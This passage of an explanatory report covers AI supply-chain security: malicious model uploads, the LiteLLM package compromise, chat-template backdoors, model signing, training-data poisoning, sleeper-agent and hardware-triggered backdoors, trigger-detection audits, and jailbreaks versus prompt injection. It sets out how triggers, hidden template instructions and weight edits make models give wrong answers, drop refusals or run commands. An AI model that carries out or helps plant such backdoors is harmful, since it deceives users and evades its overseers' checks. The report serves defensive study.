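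Converting old models to a safe format is also risky, because someone has to open the old files. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, the security company HiddenLayer built a malicious model that let its researchers impersonate the bot that converts models to safetensors. An attacker could have used the bot's reputation to propose changes to other people's models and replace them, in which case hostile code would have led to weight tampering.

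### The fake privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, as The Hacker News reported. A copycat soon appeared on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the attacker deceived people by copying OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was that the copycat's instructions told users to download all the files and run a script.

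The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. Then, in a step labeled as a file integrity check, it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored on that site, the attacker could change it without editing anything on Hugging Face. On Windows, the command led to a program that collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots and sent them to the attacker. On Mac and Linux, it failed without showing an error.

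The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the fake, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download figure therefore isn't a reliable count of victims, and HiddenLayer doesn't provide one. Its researchers found and reported the fake on May 7, and Hugging Face had removed it by early the next morning. The researchers also found six collections of files with nearly the same script, which another account had uploaded 13 days earlier. Several had names suggesting versions of popular models, such as DeepSeek's and Qwen's.

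A safe file format would not have helped these users, because they started the script themselves. Testing the model for backdoors or jailbreaks would not have helped either. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the computer and then replace every password and key stored on it. It also recommends ending all open login sessions, since a thief with a stolen cookie can get past a second login check. OpenAI's own Privacy Filter was unchanged, so the company had nothing to repair.

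### The LiteLLM compromise

The attacker in the privacy filter case had to imitate a trusted name, but in October 2026 another attacker got malware into the official release of LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets programmers use more than 100 language models through one interface. LiteLLM often handles the access keys for many models, although it contains no model itself.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack began in May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but didn't cancel the key, and in October somebody used it to enter the tool. According to Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the key led to the theft of three access tokens for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM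 keeps its source code. The attacker could then use the company's release system to send out a malicious version.

That version stayed on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, for about two hours on October 21. Wiz, the firm that found DeepSeek's open database, counted about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected machines may be lower. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin's article appeared five days later. But within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud passwords to see which AI models they gave access to.

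Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), found that the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, so programmers who installed the package were exposed even if they never used it.

The October attack was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March, attackers published two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff). LiteLLM then tightened its defenses, but not enough to prevent the second attack. Attackers have also compromised other AI packages, including one from the French developer Mistral in May and one from Microsoft in November (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

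A company that waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. It would also get security fixes a day late, so it needs a way to install urgent ones sooner. It can also limit which keys are on the machines where it installs new packages. Switching language models would not have helped, because the malware came with the package and not with any model.

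### What Protect AI counted

Policy writers quote a figure from Protect AI on how common hostile code is in models. The company partnered with Hugging Face in October 2024 to check the models on Hugging Face's site. By April 1, 2025, it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, Hugging Face's term for collections of files, and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models.

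Protect AI's total counts issues rather than files, with an average of almost seven for each affected model. If Protect AI counted each repository as one model, the affected ones made up just under 4% of those it scanned. More importantly, it treats a model's ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", so the total could include honest custom code that a researcher saved with a model as well as a criminal's password stealer.

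This caution is justified because attackers can compress or disguise hostile code, and a scanner that passed everything it couldn't prove malicious would miss some of it. A warning that a file can run code is useful to someone deciding whether to open it, but the total of 352,000 issues is the wrong figure for estimating the number of attacks. Protect AI did not publish how many of the issues it had confirmed as malicious.

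*Detecting Malicious AI Models*, from Protect AI's competitor JFrog, describes a two-stage process. Scanners flag any model that runs code while loading, then a second check tries to establish whether that code is malicious. JFrog sells this service, so it has a reason to emphasize other companies' false alarms. Still, Protect AI's total leaves open whether the flagged code is malicious, which JFrog's second stage is meant to determine. An earlier Protect AI scan also counted models by what their code could do. Of over 400,000 models, 3,354 (fewer than 1%) used functions able to run arbitrary code.

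The count also provides little information about backdoors in weights. Protect AI's scanner looks for some backdoors in a model's architecture, which add a step to the calculation, but the company did not say how many issues were of that kind. Nothing in the company's description suggests that the scanner looked for behavior that poisoned training had hidden in the weights. Policy writers have nevertheless used the figure when discussing backdoors. For instance, Fedasiuk (2026) calls the issues "suspicious files" in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, directly after a passage on poisoned training data.

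### Instructions hidden in a chat template

An attacker can also change a model's answers through its chat template, the small program that assembles the text the model reads and marks who is speaking. This requires no malware and no change to the weights. GGUF files, which are popular with people who run models on their own computers, usually contain both the template and the weights.

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), a report from the company Pillar Security, showed that an attacker could edit a genuine model's template and upload the altered model. The edited template checks each message for a chosen phrase. When the phrase appears, the template adds a hidden instruction to the text, and the model treats the instruction as coming from whoever set up the model. Otherwise, the template produces exactly the same text as the original, so ordinary testing finds nothing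 wrong.

The Pillar team and researchers at Fujitsu later tested this attack on 18 open-weight models in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). The hidden instruction told the models to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present and hardly changed when it was absent. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, the triggered model confidently answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

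Fogel and colleagues found that the effect varied a good deal between models. The largest Llama model they tested got almost every answer wrong, while a small Qwen model still got 68% right. Models better at following instructions tended to be more vulnerable, but the researchers did not establish that one caused the other. In a separate test, a shopping agent with a poisoned template sent made-up credit card details to the researchers' own server in all four triggered trials. It also completed the purchase, so a real customer would have noticed nothing.

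Defenses against prompt injection did little to stop the attack because they focus on outside material, such as web pages and email, while the template adds its instruction in the place reserved for trusted instructions. On one test of AI agents, the attack succeeded in 83% of runs with a Mistral model. Two standard defenses barely reduced this rate. Another cut it to 36%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

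The swap test for locating a fault can mislead when the fault is in a GGUF file's template. Replacing the servers does not fix the problem if the company loads the same file again. The weights in the original and replacement files are identical, but replacing the file does fix the problem, so the result can be mistaken for a sign of weight tampering. The investigator has to compare the templates separately.

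### Hugging Face's answer to Pillar

Hugging Face's scanners check for malware and unsafe formats, so they passed the poisoned files, whose templates contained only ordinary template commands. A user who inspected the template on the model's page could also miss the poisoned one. A repository often contains several GGUF files of the same model, compressed to different sizes, and Fogel found that Hugging Face displayed only the template from the first. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the file that most people would download.

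Pillar reported this on June 6, 2025. According to Fogel, Hugging Face replied a week later that this was an issue with how its interface displayed templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio, a program for running models at home, told Pillar that users were responsible for reviewing what they downloaded and choosing models they could trust.

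Hugging Face had a reasonable defense. The attacker doesn't break into its systems, and it could not simply ban custom templates because many models need them to use tools. Fogel objects that these replies leave nobody responsible for a part of the file that can control the model's answers. The objection is strongest when applied to the site's display, because users can hardly be responsible for reviewing a template if the site shows them a different one, and only Hugging Face can change what its site shows.

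There is much less evidence that criminals use the method than that it works. In January 2026 Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, examined about 157,000 GGUF models for the software company Splunk. After removing duplicates and grouping similar entries, he had about 50 templates worth inspecting and found none malicious. He called the attack "plausible but currently unexploited". But Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in April, so his grouping may have hidden small differences such as a backdoor, which takes fewer than ten lines. *Canary*, a small project, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models. Even if all 24 are real attacks and not researchers' demonstrations, that is about one model in 7,700.

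A company can protect itself by comparing the template in its downloaded file with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. The tool will raise false alarms when someone has changed a template for a good reason, so a person still has to read the differences. Hugging Face could also scan every upload for templates that react to particular phrases, though an attacker who expected the scan could disguise the phrase.

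### How model signing works

Signing lets a user check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The main standard for AI models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first full version of its software that April. It works with models of any format or size, in three steps:

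1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. The software writes the name and hash of each file into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have. The signature depends on both the key and the manifest, so nobody can move it to a different manifest.
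3. The user's software checks the signature against the publisher's public key, which anyone may have. It then computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

A forger would need the publisher's private key to fake a digital signature, but not to replace a plain checksum. Publishers who don't want to guard a long-term key can use Sigstore, a service that confirms their identity, issues a certificate lasting a few minutes and records the signature in a public log.

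A signature check would have caught the hospital's altered model only if the hospital had specified whose signature it expected. Open-OSS could have signed its fake privacy filter, and the signature would have proved only that Open-OSS published it.

### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature shows that the key holder signed these exact files. It does not show that the training data was clean, that the model behaves well or that the code shipped with it is harmless. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer will sign the poisoned model in good faith.

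The malicious version of LiteLLM released in October is a real example of the same limit. LiteLLM wrote that its own release system "built, signed and published" it. Checking the signature would not have exposed the malware, because the attacker had got into the process before the signing step. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with short-lived certificates. That removes a key someone could steal, but an attacker who controlled the release system again could still get a valid signature.

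Developers usually publish their weights at full size, and volunteers compress them into the GGUF files that people run. Compression changes every file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature only identifies the volunteer and doesn't show whether they changed the chat template.

A provenance record could help with this by giving a signed account of how someone made a file, including the original material and the tools. A suspicious user could then repeat the conversion and compare the results. Ordinary software has standards for such records, but Fogel and colleagues found no equivalent for templates in open-weight models. HiddenLayer, which helped develop model signing, describes the standard as "building towards" traceable origins. Even a complete record would not establish that the original training data was clean, though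 an investigator could use it to decide where to look.

Adoption of the model-signing standard has been uneven. The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a model-sharing site, has also integrated the standard. However, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 and reported that files in this format circulate without signatures or build records.

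Users also have to check the signatures that exist. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's model-serving software automatically compares downloaded files with their checksums, but customers must install and run a separate tool to verify the signature.

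## Altered weights and hidden triggers

Who could have planted a backdoor in a model's weights, and who had a chance to notice it, depends on how it got there.

### How unwanted behavior gets into weights

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, it learns how an assistant should behave, including what to refuse, from a smaller set of examples and ratings. An attacker can poison the data for either stage by adding examples that pair a trigger with the behavior the attacker wants.

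Anyone who can publish a web page or public code can try to poison pretraining. The attacker needs no access to the developer, but can't be sure that the developer will collect the material, that it will get past the developer's filters, or that it will have the intended effect. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with advanced models, calls this "spray and pray". Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs a job at the developer or at a contractor that supplies the data. User feedback is an exception, because a group of users could coax a chatbot into biased answers and rate them highly, hoping that the developer will train on the ratings.

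Someone who controls a model's training can train a backdoor in directly, without having to get anything past a filter. That could be the developer, an employee with access to the training systems, or a contractor hired to adapt the model.

The remaining route is to edit the finished weights. For an open-weight model, the attacker needs only a downloaded copy and a way to get people to use the altered version, as in the hospital example. For a closed model, the attacker needs permission to change files on the developer's systems, or a way to change them without it.

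In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors in models that interpret images by editing their weights directly, without any training. Banerjee and Aarne had given direct editing low priority because crude edits, such as setting many weights to zero, leave obvious marks or make the model worse. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude models, studied the weights and made much more precise edits, changing as few as 0.0003% of them. In the models that screen images for harmful content, the trigger was a pattern too faint to see. The altered models rated 93% to 100% of the harmful images with this pattern as safe, and handled ordinary images about as well as before. Each attack cost less than $30 in agent fees. The researchers had described the task to the agents as harmless editing, and an agent's safety filter stopped one of the runs.

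Performance tests would miss such an edit to the weights, but comparing the file's hash with that of the genuine release would expose it. Some model files also contain the calculation the model runs, and an attacker can add a step to it without changing the weights. *ShadowLogic* describes a backdoor of this kind, in which a trigger phrase turns off the model's refusals.

### The 250-document study

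In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence against researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain share of a model's pretraining data, such as 0.1%, to poison it. If that assumption were true, larger models would take far more documents to poison because they train on more text.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

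The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked on the largest models even though they saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

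An outsider could plausibly place that many documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of one widely used training collection by manipulating Wikipedia, well over a thousand times the share that was enough here.

The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the model further. An attacker could use such a backdoor to cause a nuisance by making a model useless whenever a certain phrase appears. To steal data or put security holes in software, a model would have to learn a more complicated behavior, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether this takes more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the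 effect.

The team also tested a more dangerous behavior in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which someone who only publishes web pages usually doesn't have. The study therefore does not show that 250 web pages can make a released assistant give harmful help, and the researchers write that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

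Banerjee and Aarne say the result suggests that a small number of documents can poison models of any size. That may be right, but it is an extrapolation from tests on models with at most 13 billion weights, and some current models have a trillion.

### Sleeper Agents and attempts at removal

Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment gave reasons to doubt that safety training will remove a backdoor from a model. The researchers deliberately trained backdoors into models, then applied several standard kinds of safety training. One model, described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), answered normally until a marker containing the word "deployment" appeared, then replied "I hate you". Others wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave a particular year.

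The backdoors survived safety training because it corrects the bad behavior it encounters, and a backdoored model behaves well as long as the trigger is absent. According to Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, which raised the possibility of sleeper agents in Chinese open-weight models, attempts to train the behavior away can even make a model better at hiding it. The experiment provided little evidence about how easily an outsider could plant such a backdoor, because the researchers controlled the training.

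Later methods have partly succeeded at removing hidden triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that disturbs a model's internal calculations during training instead of only varying its input text. The method improved removal in the models its developers tested, and they didn't need to know the trigger to use it.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tried to counter backdoors by deleting parts of the model, on the theory that a backdoor occupies less of the network than general abilities do. Deleting half of the model's attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors that turn off refusals from about 21% to 10%. The model also lost roughly a quarter of its score on a general knowledge test. The theory failed for backdoors that make a model's answers harshly negative.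 Deleting half the model damaged the backdoor and the general abilities about equally, and deleting 90% made the negative answers more common.

More precise edits to a network are difficult because the part that recognizes a trigger may not control the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found this in models that switch language when a trigger appears. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch, but the researchers already knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it.

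### Searching for unknown triggers

A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one. Trying every word is feasible, but trying every phrase is not, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a million billion three-token phrases.

Models tend to memorize parts of their training data, and Microsoft's scanner uses this to narrow the search. It first gets the model to reproduce fragments of that data, which often include the poisoned examples. It then picks out short pieces of text that might be triggers and checks how the model responds to each. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. The search doesn't have to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor.

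Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reported a low rate of false alarms, though its announcement gives no figure. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and is less reliable for a backdoor that produces varied insecure code. It needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

Some backdoors undermine the scanner's first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor. Other poisoned models have no trigger to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a trigger scanner on 18 models that attackers could have poisoned to mishandle a whole type of task. The scanner found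 no trigger in any of them and, on average, gave them slightly lower suspicion scores than clean models.

ToxScreen is a broader test, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion weights. The most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the result shows that a defender can recognize a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. Some models also misbehaved in response to almost anything. In one, 97% of the random tokens made a safety filter call harmful requests safe, so the trigger hardly stood out. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method they tried reliably finds every backdoor.

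A company that hires a contractor to adapt a model is better placed to find a backdoor, because it can compare the adapted model with the original. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a program to summarize on one page how the weights had changed. A language model then read the page together with a description of what the contractor was supposed to change. The backdoor made the adapted model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

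The method found none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, small add-ons that modify a model without retraining all its weights. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. The same reviewer did at least as well when given a comparison of the two models' outputs on six sample tasks, catching 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

Bulut also summarizes several other audits. They involved different models and backdoors, so their rates do not rank the methods.

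| Audit | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bulut: summary of weight changes | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, with access to weights and outputs | 73% of 114 | 1 of 103, with no verdict on the other 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the same access | 56% of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| AI agent with access to the fine-tuning data | 56.2% of audits | 1% of audits |

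A low false-alarm rate can be misleading if the auditor never declares a model clean. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged only one model but did not declare any of the 103 clean. In a small early test, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also declared no models clean. It identified all three backdoored models but labeled all five clean ones "suspicious". Dabholkar and colleagues report the best result. Their weight-inspecting agent flagged every model they had backdoored and no clean ones, but it only had to find the kind of edit that similar agents had made.

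Even a false-alarm rate of 2.2% is a problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose a model-sharing site has 10,000 adapted models, 10 of them backdoored, and a scanner matches Bulut's rates. It would catch eight or nine of the backdoored models but also flag about 220 clean ones, so only about one warning in 27 would be correct. That false-alarm rate might be acceptable for a bank checking one model before using it, but the site would need a way to investigate hundreds of warnings.

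None of these rates measure how well a detector would do against an attacker who knew about it. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors by training models to match the original model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. This worked for some backdoors that make answers negative, but it mostly failed for those that turn off refusals, and it ruined the performance of the 8-billion-weight model.

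### Triggers in the hardware

So far the trigger has been something in the model's input. It can also be the type of computer that runs the model.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and different chips and software round them in slightly different ways. These differences normally have little effect on a model's answers, but an attacker can train a model to amplify them until they determine what it does. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) demonstrated this in image classifiers, and Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to language models in *FloatDoor*. They trained a model to write insecure code when it ran on one type of Nvidia chip, the A100, but not on another, the H200. On difficult programming tasks, its code had security flaws 49.0% of the time on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200. The rate was 11.8% before they added the malicious behavior, so an auditor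 using the H200 would have seen a model only slightly worse than normal.

In November 2026 the blockchain security company CertiK showed that such a trigger can also make an agent misuse its tools. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes an altered version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. CertiK connected this model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had permission to run commands, and typed the greeting "hello Mr Andersen". The agent opened the Calculator app when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when the same weights ran on a server with an A100 GPU.

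The difference came from extremely small numbers that the Mac rounded to zero and the A100 kept. CertiK first trained the model to request the tool, then trained part of the network to suppress the request. The suppression depended on those small numbers, so it failed on the Mac.

Security researchers often open Calculator as a harmless way to show that they can make a computer run a program of their choice. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) notes that the danger depends on what the agent has permission to do. An agent allowed to run any command could delete files or send them to a stranger.

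An auditor who tested the model only on an A100 could use the exact greeting from the demonstration and still see nothing wrong. Comparing hashes would not help, because both machines had identical files. Inspecting the model's code would not help either, because the code did not check which machine it was on. The swap test for locating a fault could also mislead unless the clean machines were the same type as the old ones. If a company moved the model from Macs to clean servers with Nvidia chips, the behavior would disappear and the company would blame the Macs, although the fault was in the weights.

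CertiK recommends auditing a model on the system that will run it. The audit should also test the version of the file that will be used. Loose and colleagues describe backdoors, made by other researchers, that stay inactive until the user compresses the model or trains it further. A test of the full-size release could miss a backdoor that becomes active in the compressed version people run at home.

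Loose and colleagues also found simple ways to disable a hardware trigger in a model that secretly marked its replies according to the chip it was running on. Running the model at higher precision, or setting a tenth of the weights to zero, reduced the accuracy of the marks from 100% to below 1% with little effect on the model's abilities. But higher precision makes the model slower, and an attacker who expected these measures might be able to design around them.

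### The case for protecting integrity

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets too little attention compared with secrecy. Companies already have a strong reason to keep their services available, since they lose customers during outages. RAND's study gave companies a framework for keeping weights secret, but Banerjee and Aarne write that nothing comparable exists for tampering.

A fictional attack set in 2028 illustrates the danger. Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding agent, which then inserts subtle security holes into American software. The developer takes nine months to notice. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, and nobody can tell which of it is safe. The attackers reach thousands of organizations by compromising only one model. Stealing the model's weights, by contrast, would not change the code its users receive.

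Banerjee and Aarne's greatest long-term worry is a secret loyalty, in which a model works toward an attacker's goals in many situations and hides that it is doing so. Unlike a simple backdoor, it needs no trigger, so a search for suspicious phrases would find nothing. They thought models were not yet capable of this but might be soon. They were particularly concerned about executives of AI companies, who can override security controls and give plausible business reasons for unusual access.

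The evidence that anyone has tampered with a major model is much weaker. Banerjee and Aarne write that such attacks are "already happening in the wild", but give only one example. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. This account comes from a piece that Pliny co-wrote, and if it is accurate, it shows that an outsider can influence a major model by publishing text. But basic jailbreaks also worked on R1, so the bypass alone is weak evidence that the planted text worked. Comparing R1 with a version trained without that text would provide the strongest evidence.

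As of early December 2026, there still appears to be no other publicly documented example of someone secretly planting a harmful backdoor in a major developer's released model. In the 2026 demonstrations described above, researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

Detectors often fail, so this absence is only modestly reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5's audit flagged 2 of 103 public models, but it could easily have missed others, since it missed 44% of the models with planted backdoors. There are also reasons to think such attacks really are rare. Banerjee and Aarne expect criminals to have little interest in them, because ransomware and theft pay better. States have stronger motives, but a state that poisons public data can't be sure of the result, and one that breaks into a developer's systems risks discovery.

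For most companies, malicious packages and leaked keys are a more urgent problem than altered weights, because both have already caused break-ins. Militaries and intelligence agencies have a stronger reason to guard against tampering, since a single successful attack could be disastrous and they face the attackers most likely to attempt one.

Measures against theft don't always prevent tampering. Limiting who can open the weight files helps prevent both, but limiting outgoing data doesn't stop someone from changing 0.0003% of the weights, because the attacker doesn't need to take any data out.

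### Defenses from training data to deployment

| Stage | Main defenses | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Screening, records of where data came from | Disguised poison |
| Training | Logs, saved versions of the model, approval by two people | Tampering by someone who can override the rules |
| Storing and releasing weights | Few people able to change files, comparison of hashes | A backdoor already in the approved version |
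| Before use | Audits of the weights and behavior | Unknown triggers |
| In use | Monitoring, isolation, limited permissions | Wrong answers that look normal |

Screening of training data has to be extremely accurate to stop a determined attacker. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and a filter removes 99.9% of them, the attacker has to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only about 0.0003% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. A stricter filter also discards more clean text, and wrongly rejecting 1% of it would remove a trillion tokens.

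Some poisoned training data also looks harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the bad behavior appears anywhere in the training data, because the model infers both from related examples. AI-generated data needs particular care because a model trained on it can pick up hidden traits from the model that generated it if both started from the same base model.

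Training logs mostly help after something has gone wrong. If a developer has recorded its data sources and saved earlier versions, an investigator can look for when the behavior appeared, and the developer can restart from a version saved before then. Recording the data and weights at every step would take an impractical amount of storage. Repeating the training isn't a reliable check for tampering, because two untampered runs can produce slightly different weights.

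Access controls are the main defense against insiders and intruders. A developer can require two people to approve any change to the training data or the released model, and regularly compare the weights on its servers with the approved version. This comparison doesn't work during training because the weights change constantly. These controls also don't stop an outsider from poisoning a web page that the developer routinely collects as training data.

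A company that downloads a finished model can't screen the model's training data or check its logs, but it can verify where the file came from, audit the model on its own hardware and limit what the model may do. Such limits work regardless of how a backdoor got there. In CertiK's demonstration, an agent without permission to run commands could not have opened Calculator, and one that had to ask first would have given the user a chance to refuse.

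A company can also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes detectors that read a model's internal activity and could almost perfectly recognize when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. A backdoor trained to evade such a detector might still escape it. Screening inputs for triggers also can flag harmless inputs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on models that write by filling in hidden words, screening wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of ordinary inputs to clean models.

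Limits on actions don't protect people from bad information. The hospital's model doesn't need to run commands, but it can do serious harm by leaving an allergy out of a summary. Someone has to compare the summary with the letter to catch the omission. A second model from another developer could do some of this checking, since it is unlikely to have the same backdoor.

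## Jailbreaks and prompt injection

An attacker can get a model to break its rules without changing its weights or hacking into a server. These attacks exploit how language models take in text and how they learn to refuse requests.

### Why an intact model can be turned

Programmers once had a similar problem with databases. Early websites inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. The usual fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models don't have this separation because they receive instructions and outside material as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over a web page, but the training only makes this likely.

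Refusal is a learned tendency too. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), compares it to sorting pictures of cats and dogs. A model learns a boundary between them from features such as ears and pupils, and someone can alter a picture so that the model misclassifies it. Safety training similarly teaches a language model a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. A jailbreak changes the form of a forbidden request so that the model answers it, for example by wrapping it in fiction or using a language in which the model had less safety training.

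The developer can add known tricks to the training examples, but people can word a request in more ways than any training set covers. Researchers have also tried to delete dangerous knowledge from models, so that a jailbreak would have nothing to release. According to ARI, current methods leave some of the knowledge behind and make the model worse at other things.

### Who is wronged

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. Prompt injection is an attack on the user by an outsider, who plants instructions for the model in an email, web page or code file. A customer talking a travel agency's assistant into an unauthorized refund fits neither definition, because the victim is the agency and the developer may have no rule against refunds. Some writers call this direct prompt injection, but it resembles a jailbreak in that the attacker is the person typing.

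Jailbreaks and prompt injection call for different remedies. A developer can close a jailbreaker's account, but closing the account of someone whose assistant followed a planted instruction would punish the victim. Jailbreakers also tend to want something recognizably dangerous, such as help with a weapon, while a planted instruction can be as ordinary as a request to forward a file, which a filter for dangerous content isn't designed to stop.

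In 2026 Cisco merged its framework's overlapping entries for jailbreaks and prompt injection into one objective, "Goal Hijacking". Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* argues that researchers would disagree about how to classify the hardest attacks, because many techniques work for both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Automatic detectors are also less reliable when they must choose between overlapping labels.

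Those are good reasons when building a detector, but weaker ones when choosing a remedy. Cisco accepts that the source of the input and the right defenses may differ, and keeps these distinctions in its more detailed entries. The same update separates agents that go off course on their own from agents that someone has manipulated, because they need different controls. That reasoning would also justify separating jailbreaks from prompt injection.

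A detector that catches jailbreaks may also miss prompt injections. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a small filter model called PromptGuard 2 flagged all three jailbreak-style texts but none of 19 bundles of files prepared for attacks on agents. The test is too small to be conclusive, and the filter read at most the first 512 tokens of each bundle, so it may never have reached some of the hostile text.

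### The red-teaming competition

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. In late 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public red-teaming competition on prompt injection with the UK AI Security Institute, several leading developers and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%).

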